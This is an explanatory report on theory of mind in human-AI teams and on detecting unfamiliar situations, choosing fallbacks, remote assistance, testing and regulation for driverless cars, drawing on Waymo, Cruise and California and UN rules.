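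Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether improving a model's scores on theory-of-mind tests makes it more helpful. They took prompting and training methods that raise these scores and applied them to GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The models then helped simulated users solve problems, edit documents and write code. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. In problem-solving, GPT-4o scored 83.2% unmodified and between 82.6% and 83.4% with the different methods.

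The results for emotional support were more promising. Each of the two prompting methods raised the average rating of GPT-4o's replies in counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58. However, when 100 people ranked the models' replies in conversations about their own problems, they had no significant preference. Training also lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct. No people took part in the problem-solving tests, so those results depend on how realistic the simulated users were.

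These trials are evidence against adding the particular modules, prompts and training methods they tested, not against theory of mind in general. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' agent revised its description of the person only about six times per game, too seldom to follow changing plans. In the nested training described in the previous section, agents practised with partners who adapted to them, and this did improve results with people. Such practice directly rewards an agent for responding well, whereas a written description of a partner's mind helps only if it is accurate, arrives in time and improves the agent's actions.

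### When modelling a mind is worth the effort

A team may also gain nothing from modelling other minds if its task doesn't require it. *Thoughts on Five Years at ICT* (Gurney, 2025) argues that theory of mind may be superfluous when an interaction has a clear solution, but becomes essential when the situation is too complex to solve directly. For example, the US defence research programme ASIST built AI coaches with theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams. The teams could do very well without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind was largely redundant.

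Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, turns this argument into a rule. An agent should start modelling another mind when

λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1| > θ

IA is the information asymmetry, or how much the two parties' knowledge differs. AT is how readily the agent can work out the right action alone. Both run from 0 to 1. RS is the agent's own reasoning ability divided by its estimate of the other's, so the last term grows when the agent thinks the two are badly matched. The weights λ and the threshold θ have no fixed values. A second rule then determines whether to accept the result, based on the strength of the available signals, the agent's ability and the complexity of the situation.

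To try the rule on a car, we set all the weights and the threshold to 1. We assume the car and the other driver are equally able, so the last term is 0. The other values below are also invented.

| Situation | IA | AT | Total | Model the other mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet four-way stop | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| Patrol car sweeping across the lanes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| School bus with its stop arm out | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | No |
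| School bus slowing, arm not yet out | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | Yes |

These answers are sensible because a fixed rule is enough for dealing with a school bus only after its stop arm is out. Other values could give worse answers, so the example illustrates the argument but doesn't confirm it.

The rule can also call for mind modelling when there is no information asymmetry, even though Gurney considers such asymmetry a precondition for useful mind modelling. Suppose two delivery robots share all their data and face a scheduling problem that neither can solve, so that IA and AT are both 0. If one robot is slightly more capable, the total exceeds 1 and the rule calls for modelling the other's mind. Gurney acknowledges the problem and suggests multiplying by IA instead of adding it, which would bring the robots' total to 0.

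Gurney designed the model for conflicts and expects cooperation to need different weights. Nobody has yet validated it in simulation. It may explain why modelling the partner could add little in the burger kitchen, where both cooks could see every order and ingredient, and the agent's default rule of preparing the most urgent order already worked fairly well. It explains less about the burning building, where accurate predictions about the partner would have helped but the agent's were poor. Neither rule tracks how often the agent's predictions about a particular partner have been right.

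### What people believe about the machine

People also need an accurate idea of what their machine partner knows and can do. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and morality, first alone and then with a language model. Their scores rose by an estimated average of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama by itself did worse than the average person.

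Riedl and Weidmann used a language model to rate how well each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but not reliably better alone. The same person also tended to get better replies on questions where their messages were rated higher. The ratings correlate only weakly (0.22) with the part of people's skill with AI that their solo ability doesn't predict. The relationship may not be causal, since a clear message can get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew.

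Conversation seems to matter too. In a second dataset, 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not discuss it. They did better than people working alone when the advice was right, and worse on every question where it was wrong.

Reliance of this kind can become harmful when conditions change. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and follows an AI's advice 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person will be right 86% of the time. If a new environment lowers the AI's accuracy to 60% and the person keeps following it at the same rate, their accuracy falls to 62%, which is worse than working alone.

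Even a software update that improves the AI can make the team less accurate, as Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Suppose half of a team's cases are routine and half are unusual. The AI gets every routine case right but only 60% of the unusual ones. Its partner therefore leaves it the routine cases and handles the unusual ones, with 80% accuracy, so the team is right 90% of the time. An update then changes the AI's accuracy to 85% on routine cases and 95% on unusual ones. The AI's overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but if the partner divides the work as before, the team's accuracy falls to 82.5%.

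People could learn about such changes from experience, and researchers have begun to measure this learning. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated an AI's accuracy before and after each trial, and chose whether to do the task themselves or hand it to the AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates learning from inertia in similar data from 240 people, who each had ten trials with an AI on each of three kinds of task.

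Ten trials may be too few even for an ideal learner to be confident that an AI has become less accurate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 60%, and then sees four errors in ten trials. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises to only 54%. A driver has much less evidence, because a car's serious errors may be thousands of kilometres apart.

People's stated trust in a machine is also a poor guide to whether they will rely on it. Gurney reports that people's earlier responses to an AI's recommendations predicted better than trust questionnaires whether they would follow later ones. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, notes that people sometimes rely on an AI they don't trust, for instance out of obedience to authority.

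### Taking over from a partly automated car

A driver who misjudges what a partly automated car can handle may have only seconds to correct the mistake. Most recent experiments study what happens after the car signals the driver to take over. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), participants in a simulator at Delft University of Technology took over nine times, in different traffic and while doing different tasks. The car alerted them seven seconds before it would have hit a crash ahead, or about 194 metres at 100 km/h. *When Context Dominates* (2026) compares takeovers for two types of hazard, including while the driver is having a conversation or doing a memory task.

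*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after the handover, when a driver's understanding of the situation is changing quickly. Sensors on the pedals and steering wheel recorded the responses of 41 people. They were 23 years old on average and had less than four years' driving experience, so the measurements may not apply to older or more experienced drivers.

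These experiments are useful for deciding how early a car should ask for help, but they show less about whether drivers know its limits. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the researchers explained the car's abilities and limits before the experiment. The car's requests, like those in Delft, came within a minute of the start of each automated drive. An owner may go months without a request and miss the notice that an update has changed what the car can do.

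The car in these experiments also detects that it needs help. If fog or an unusual lane closure makes a real car's software fail without triggering a request for help, the driver has to notice the problem. A driver who has learned to expect a warning may be looking elsewhere.

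## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and stopping safely

A driverless car has to detect when its software is failing, because there is nobody inside to notice. It doesn't need to handle every situation well if it can recognise the ones it can't handle and then slow down, ask a person for help or stop.

To recognise an unfamiliar situation and stop safely, a car needs an unfamiliarity score, a threshold above which it acts, a fallback action and often an answer from a remote assistant. One part can fail while the others work. In April 2026, for example, a Waymo detected the water on a flooded road but did not stop.

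### Measuring unfamiliarity

One common score compares several neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. They learn much the same answers where the training data contain plenty of examples. Elsewhere, nothing forces them to agree. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this idea to driving. Each network k estimates the likelihood q_k that an expert driver would follow a plan y in a scene x, and the score is the variance of the logarithms:

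u(y) = Var[log q_k(y | x)], taken over the networks k

If three networks give a plan −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, the variance is less than 0.01. If they give it −2, −4 and −9, the variance is 8.7.

Another score measures the distance from the current scene to the nearest training examples, usually in a network's internal representation of the images. This needs only one network, but the result depends on which differences the representation emphasises. A bus with a new advertisement may be far from every training example, even though the advertisement doesn't matter. A school bus that has just swung out its stop arm may still be close to the training examples, because the arm takes up little of the image.

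A car can also check its own predictions. It predicts where nearby vehicles will go, observes where they went, and so obtains a stream of errors. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the start of an unfamiliar situation as an unknown moment when these errors begin to follow a different distribution. A standard way to find such a moment is to keep a running sum,

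S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(g(e_t) / f(e_t))),

where e_t is the latest error, and f and g are its probability densities in familiar and unfamiliar situations. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b.

Raising b by 2.3 makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer but delays true alarms. If each error after the change adds 0.5 to the sum on average, the extra delay is about 4.6 steps. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 14 metres during that delay. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) likewise evaluates monitors by their delay and by the average time between false alarms. The formula also requires g, which is unknown for an unanticipated situation. The 2025 method therefore offers guarantees for any shift above a chosen minimum size.

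### Planning for the worst case

Filos and colleagues also used the disagreement between networks to choose a safer plan. Suppose a car trained without roundabouts meets one. The first network scores driving straight over the island at −1 and going round it at −3. The second scores them at −9 and −4. A car using only the first network would drive over the island. The worst-case planner rates each plan by its lowest score, which is −9 for driving over the island and −4 for going round, so it chooses to go round.

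The networks were trained on drives through one simulated town and tested in closed loop on roads with features the town lacked. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Several, highest score | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Several, average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Several, lowest score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

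Averaging did about as well as planning for the worst case, so the results are better evidence for using several networks than for planning pessimistically. Even the best planner failed at most roundabouts. The networks could disagree about every plan, in which case the least bad one may still be bad.

To test whether the score could warn of a crash, Filos and colleagues collected, for each method, 50 scenes that ended in a crash and checked the score four seconds before it. The variance was a useful warning, but a single network's likelihood was not. They then had the car query an expert whenever the variance was too high and learn from the answers, which raised its success rate. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which was always available. Filos and colleagues warn that a network updated this way may forget what it learned earlier.

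### Conformal prediction

Filos and colleagues set their threshold so that the monitor would miss a chosen share of failures in a validation dataset. This requires recorded failures, and future failures may look different from those. Conformal prediction instead sets a threshold from successful runs and provides a guarantee about false alarms.

To use it, an engineer collects scores from n successful runs and sorts them. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

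k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the proof makes no assumption about the quality of the score. A monitor that produced random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, and it would raise an alarm in 5% of successful runs and 5% of failures.

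It also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A new environment breaks this assumption. If dimmer lights in a new kitchen raise every score, a robot may stop in 40% of the runs it would have completed, even though its engineers set α to 5%. More alarms may be welcome there, but the engineers can no longer predict how many there will be.

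Recent detectors for vision-language-action models use a threshold that changes during the task, because a robot's normal score may rise when it grasps an object and fall afterwards. *FailureSpot* (2026) calculates this threshold from successful runs of familiar tasks. To test the detector, its developers reviewed recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, for example by missing the object or getting stuck. They measured how early the detector raised an alarm, as well as its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failing moments it flags and the share of normal moments it does not flag.

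*SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered conditions can make such a detector more reliable under distribution shift. This applies varied training to the detector, and someone again has to choose which conditions to vary.

Balanced accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well a detector would work in everyday use, where failures are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of normal cases, so its balanced accuracy is 90%. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, more than 99.9% of its alarms will be false.

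### Missed hazards and needless alarms

This becomes a practical problem in a large fleet. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 cars driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time.

Suppose one mile in 10,000, or 400 miles a week, contains a hazard the software would mishandle, and a monitor produces one result per mile. The table compares three invented thresholds.

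| Threshold | Hazards missed per week | Needless alarms per week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: misses 10%, false alarm on 1% of ordinary miles | 40 | 40,000 | 0.9% |
| Medium: misses 30%, false alarm on 0.1% | 120 | 4,000 | 6.5% |
| High: misses 50%, false alarm on 0.01% | 200 | 400 | 33% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches 80 more hazards but causes 36,000 more needless alarms, or 450 for each additional hazard caught. This is worthwhile if an alarm makes the car slow down for a few seconds, but not if it makes the car stop in a freeway lane. An engineer therefore needs to know what the fallback will be before choosing the threshold.

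If p is the probability of a hazard, the fallback is worthwhile when

p × cost of a missed hazard > (1 − p) × cost of a needless fallback.

If missing the hazard is 1,000 times as costly, the car should act whenever p exceeds about 0.1%.

No threshold helps with hazards that leave the score unchanged. Suppose every road in the training data with clear lane markings was open. Five networks trained on this data may all learn that clear markings mean an open lane. They would then agree that a closed lane with its old markings was open, and their variance would be low. If a fifth of the hazards look this ordinary, even the low threshold in the table flags only about 1% of that fifth, the same share as for ordinary miles. Some of Waymo's cars may have entered closed freeway lanes in this way, since the company said they might not have recognised the construction zone, but it has not published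 the monitors' scores.

### Keeping cars within their limits

A company can avoid some hazards by enforcing the car's operational design domain. It is easy to check a position against a map or the time against a schedule, but other limits depend on perception. A rule against driving through deep water works only if the car can detect the water or somebody watching the weather knows where it is.

A car that is limited in where it may go still needs a fallback, because the weather can change during a trip. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a fallback when a car leaves its operational design domain or has certain system failures. Unless a person takes over, the software must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

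After the April flood, Waymo restricted its cars on faster roads that were likely to flood. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets during a November storm and caused traffic jams. The company then paused its service in the city.

Regulators can enforce limits as well. Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked junctions and emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the department's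 new powers to limit a fleet's size, its speed, or the locations and weather in which it operates. In November, the department used its power over location to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

The new rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars electronically. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. This helps with dangers no car could recognise, such as a gas leak, because someone who knows about them alerts the company.

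### Asking a person for help

Remote assistants usually advise a driverless vehicle rather than steer it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that an Aurora driverless truck may request a specialist's advice about an unusual road closure, but follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

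Waymo told the US Senate in a similar letter that its cars send questions to a pool of agents, who answer within seconds on average. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before an agent does. Tesla's remote operators can also drive a car directly as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph.

None of the seven companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, would disclose how often their cars receive remote help. Most disclosed their average transmission delays, which ranged from roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. The senator's office considers such delays a risk, and they could be one when a person drives the car remotely. When the person only advises the car, how long they need to understand the scene and whether their answer is right probably matter more.

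On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives these facts as preliminary and does not yet explain why the agent answered wrongly.

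In this case, the car stopped and asked the right question. All seven companies claim that their software would reject dangerous advice. A car can refuse to drive into a cyclist it has detected, but it is much less able to reject an answer about something it was unsure of.

A cautious car could still require more evidence when an error would be serious. Suppose it puts the probability that the signals are active at 60%, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. One "No" lowers the probability to 1.5%. If passing wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should still wait, because waiting is the better choice at any probability above about 0.1%. A second, independent "No" would lower the probability to 0.015%, but two agents who watch the same unclear video are not fully independent, so the second answer may lower it by less.

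### When every car asks at once

Waymo appears to have more than enough agents for the average workload. Even at the low threshold in the example above, the fleet would send only four requests a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute.

This comparison is reassuring only if the cars need help at different times. If 1,000 cars request help at once, the last one waits about seven minutes. Something similar happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. According to the State Assembly's background paper, emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

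More agents would shorten the queue, but so would fewer requests from the cars. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could pass dark signals more decisively. This is a simple use of causal reasoning, because one power cut explains all the dark signals in a district, and a car with that information has less reason to treat each signal as a new problem. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it will reduce the number of cars available if its remote staff are too busy.

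Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis stopped in the power cut were blocking others, so staff might have to move certain cars first. This is difficult if the software and the agents treat each car as a separate case.

### When stopping is the hazard

A false alarm can cause a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The State Assembly's paper describes how harmless rounding errors could make a diagnostic safety check report that the car's location was wrong. The automated driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Shutting down a moving car's driving system is unsafe unless something else can steer the car.

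A vehicle that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. The same paper reports that 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes recorded by the California DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show how many followed needless braking, but federal regulators investigated Cruise over hard braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

California's new rules should produce better data on stops. They require companies to report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive it away. The reports must include how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. Companies must report hard braking only for cars with testing permits, so the public will learn less about needless braking by cars in commercial service.

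### Choosing a safe fallback

A car can't tell from a high unfamiliarity score which fallback is safe. The Waymo that collided with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The Cruise car that hit a pedestrian in 2023 also stopped, but then pulled over by itself with her underneath. Choosing correctly between staying and pulling over requires predicting how moving the car would affect the injured person, which is a causal question.

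A simple rule could cover much of this. If a car that hit a pedestrian always stayed still until somebody had checked, it would avoid Cruise's error without a causal model. But on a freeway, the rule might leave the car and its passengers stopped in fast traffic.

Richens and Everitt's proof implies the same thing. The car that always left its lane could ignore what cones meant only because leaving was equally safe everywhere. If a new environment can also change how dangerous the fallback is, a car that must keep its losses small needs to know what affects that danger.

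Other people's intentions can matter just as much. On Interstate 280, a car that detected only that the zigzagging patrol cars were unfamiliar could have stopped in its lane with traffic approaching from behind. During the San Francisco power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. Waiting at a dark signal for a remote agent's answer is normally a sensible precaution, but a car that does so while an officer is waving it through obstructs traffic.

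## Testing a system before it enters a new environment

Before a company sends its cars to a new city, or back onto freeways, it needs to know how often they will meet something they can't handle. But at that point its evidence can come only from roads the cars have already driven, recordings and simulations. That evidence is useful only if the new conditions resemble the old ones in the ways that affect how well the cars cope.

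### What Waymo's miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

Waymo counts its own crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and traffic estimates from the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes missing from police records. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%, and Waymo applies no correction to those. The advantage over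 the average driver on these streets is too large to be explained by how the crashes are counted.

The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Each of these cities was once new to Waymo's cars, and the cars' crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human rate does. This is good evidence that the cars could drive safely in another city of the same kind. The reduction in crash rate compared with human drivers varies a lot, mainly because people crash much more often in some cities than in others, so the reduction in the next city may differ from 82%.

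The figures are much less informative about freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a comparison. Of the 841 injury crashes that it estimates its cars avoided, 389 were collisions between vehicles at intersections, which freeways don't have. The reduction in rear-end collisions, which do happen on freeways, was only 48%. The figures also count only crashes, so the incidents that led California to bar the cars from freeways, in which cars entered closed lanes without hitting anything, would not have changed the 82% even if Waymo had included freeways.

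None of the five cities gets much snow, so the comparison provides no evidence about winter driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The total also combines every version of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes firm conclusions difficult, because today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. In a hypothetical example, older versions drove 95% of the miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and a faulty new version drove the other 5% with 5 per million. The combined rate would be 0.725, which is 81% below the human rate, even though the version now on the road crashes more often than people do.

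Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. The first point is somewhat persuasive, since the fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March and added almost a fifth of the total in the following three months.

Waymo uses a separate approval process to decide whether a new version is ready, and treats the crash record as a check on that process. This is probably the best argument that past miles are relevant, since a process that has approved safe software for five cities may well do so for a sixth. But the same process presumably approved the August 2025 release that sent cars past stopped school buses, and the June 2026 software that still drove into closed lanes.

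### What a run without failures proves

Before relying on a new version, a company might drive it for n miles and count how often it makes a particular mistake. Suppose it never does. If mistakes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none is

P(no mistakes) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound on the mistake rate λ is the rate at which the probability of no mistakes in n miles, e^(−λn), falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 3.00/n, so after three million miles without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles.

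Measuring how often rare events happen takes very long test runs. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to establish that it was no worse. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in those n miles. If a condition makes up a share w of the miles, the bound for that condition is 3/(wn). The table applies this to a fleet that has driven 271.3 million miles without making a particular mistake.

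| Share of miles in the condition | Miles in the condition | Upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 271.3 million | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 million | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,713 | 1,100 |
| None | 0 | No bound |

A condition that occurred in one mile in 100,000 in the old city may occur in one in 100 in the new one. The fleet's record of no mistakes would then be compatible with a mistake about every 900 miles in a condition that has become common.

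Independence is also doubtful, because cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same place, as seven Waymos did on 18 May. If each failure involves seven cars, a test with no failures puts an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of such failures, but only 21/n on the rate of individual errors.

### Cities and events kept out of training

Developers can test how a system handles a new city by keeping some cities or seasons out of the training data and testing the system on those. This test covers whatever differs between the training cities and the test cities, including differences nobody thought to list. It assumes that the next city will differ from the training cities in similar ways. For example, a system trained in Phoenix and tested in Austin has not been tested in snow.

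The sample size is then the number of cities, however many miles the cars drive in each. With five successes in five cities chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of cities where the system would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Lowering that bound below 10% takes 29 cities without a failure. Companies also choose cities for their good weather and willing officials, so the bound would not apply to the places they avoided.

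NVIDIA ran this kind of test on Alpamayo-R1 in new regions. In difficult situations, the model's path error was 12% lower than that of a model that doesn't generate reasons. This result helps in choosing between the two models, but not in predicting how much either one's performance would drop in a new region.

A test city also becomes less useful as developers reuse it, because a company that releases the version with the best score has in effect trained on the test. If 20 poor versions each have a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

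Collections of rare events help with the narrower problem that known hazards may become more frequent. A researcher might gather recordings of roadworks and test the system only on those. WorkDrive's best model, for example, planned paths that overlapped an obstacle in 7% of cases. An engineer can convert such a score into an error rate on the road only by knowing how common the event is. A car that mishandled 7% of work zones and met one every 1,000 miles would make 70 errors per million miles, or 700 in a city with ten times as many roadworks. This calculation assumes that the recorded zones are typical of those the car will meet, and it leaves out kinds of hazard that nobody recorded.

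### Letting the system drive in simulation

WorkDrive's test was open-loop. Open-loop and closed-loop scores average the loss over different situations:

open loop: average of ℓ(π(o)), with o drawn from the human's drives

closed loop: average of ℓ(π(o)), with o drawn from the system's own drives

The scores can therefore differ greatly even on the same street. For example, CausalVAD made a large gain in open-loop tests but only a modest one in closed-loop tests. Open-loop tests can also be too harsh, because a system that passes a lorry safely on the left gets a large error if the human driver passed on the right.

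Closed-loop tests of dangerous events need a simulator. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so testing a driverless car only on them may miss mistakes specific to driverless cars.

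Some simulators are world models learned from recordings, which can generate far more situations than engineers could build by hand, including states that a car reaches through its own errors. The test results are trustworthy only if the world model predicts those situations correctly, and a world model trained on the same recordings as the driving software may have the same gaps. The robot policy WorldVLA, which learns to predict images, had a 14.5% success rate with new backgrounds. This is indirect evidence that learning to predict images does not prevent such gaps.

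More simulated miles cannot correct an inaccurate simulator. Let d be the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any outcome of a drive. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

If d, the difference between the simulator and reality, is 1%, even ten million simulated drives without a failure cannot show that fewer than 1% of real drives would fail. Estimating d requires comparing the simulator with real drives, and there are no data yet from real drives in a new environment.

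### Changing one element of a scene

A test can also target the cues a system relies on. The tester changes one element of a scene that the system handles well and checks whether its behaviour changes when, and only when, it should. For example, a tester could remove the cones from a closed lane and place cones beside an open one to see whether a car uses cones as a stand-in for the closure. This can expose the shortcut before the car enters a city where crews mark closures differently.

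Results so far suggest that tests in familiar scenes greatly overstate how well a system will perform in new ones. On CausalDriveBench, the most accurate model's path error more than quadrupled when the question specified a change to the scene. Robot policies with near-perfect scores often failed when someone moved an object a few centimetres.

The method requires the tester to know which elements to change and what the right response would be. An edited image may also look odd enough to disturb the system for reasons unrelated to the change. Changing one element at a time misses failures caused by combinations of changes. A car might cope with missing cones and with dusk separately but fail when the cones are missing at dusk. With 20 elements that can each be present or absent, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs of changes and more than a million possible scenes.

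### Hazards without a fault

Safety engineers traditionally looked for parts that break, but a Waymo may enter a closed lane even when every sensor and line of code works as its designers intended. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards, which arise when the intended design is inadequate for a situation or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It calls the absence of such hazards "safety of the intended functionality".

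The standard sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous situations safe, and they search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that a fleet's next mile will bring a kind of event it has never encountered. If the fleet has driven n miles and encountered k kinds of event exactly once, that probability is roughly k/n. With 20 such kinds in 100,000 miles, a new kind should appear about once every 5,000 miles. Like the 3/n bound, the estimate holds only while the mix of conditions stays the same, and a move to a new city can bring many new kinds of event at once.

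### The United Nations regulation

The UN forum's vote on driverless vehicles in June 2026 did not bring its regulation into force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel text, the global technical regulation, is for countries with other approval systems, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to Sidley, this parallel text would not change American law by itself, and the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its own rules.

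Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both texts require manufacturers to show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers do so in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable, and neither text relies mainly on a driving test. They also need a safety management system, which auditors inspect, and have to monitor their vehicles on the road and report safety problems.

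Sidley's account of the January draft of the technical regulation describes evidence from test tracks, public roads and simulation. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible, and authorities may demand further tests. The driving requirements are general and contain no numerical thresholds. For example, one says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

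This flexibility is useful for new environments, because developers would soon train on a fixed test and make its conditions familiar. But much then depends on how each company defines its standard of comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. No single approach would be presumed better.

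Waymo's 82% figure would not be enough to answer the question, because its comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers. For its own assessments, Waymo also uses a model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive.

Countries may set stricter rules than the draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China's representative at a UN meeting in January described a national regulation that builds on the draft with additional and more detailed provisions.

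### What California requires

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test ordinary-sized cars for 50,000 miles throughout the intended operational design domain before offering the public rides in them. To change the conditions of an existing permit, the company needs 25,000 test miles.

By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Showing that the rate is no higher than the human one would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The requirement is better understood as a minimum amount of driving on the roads in question, and the word "throughout" may matter more than the number of miles.

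The rest of the evidence has to come from a safety case, which must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and operations. For a change to an existing permit, the supporting data can come from road tests or simulation, and the department may consult outside experts.

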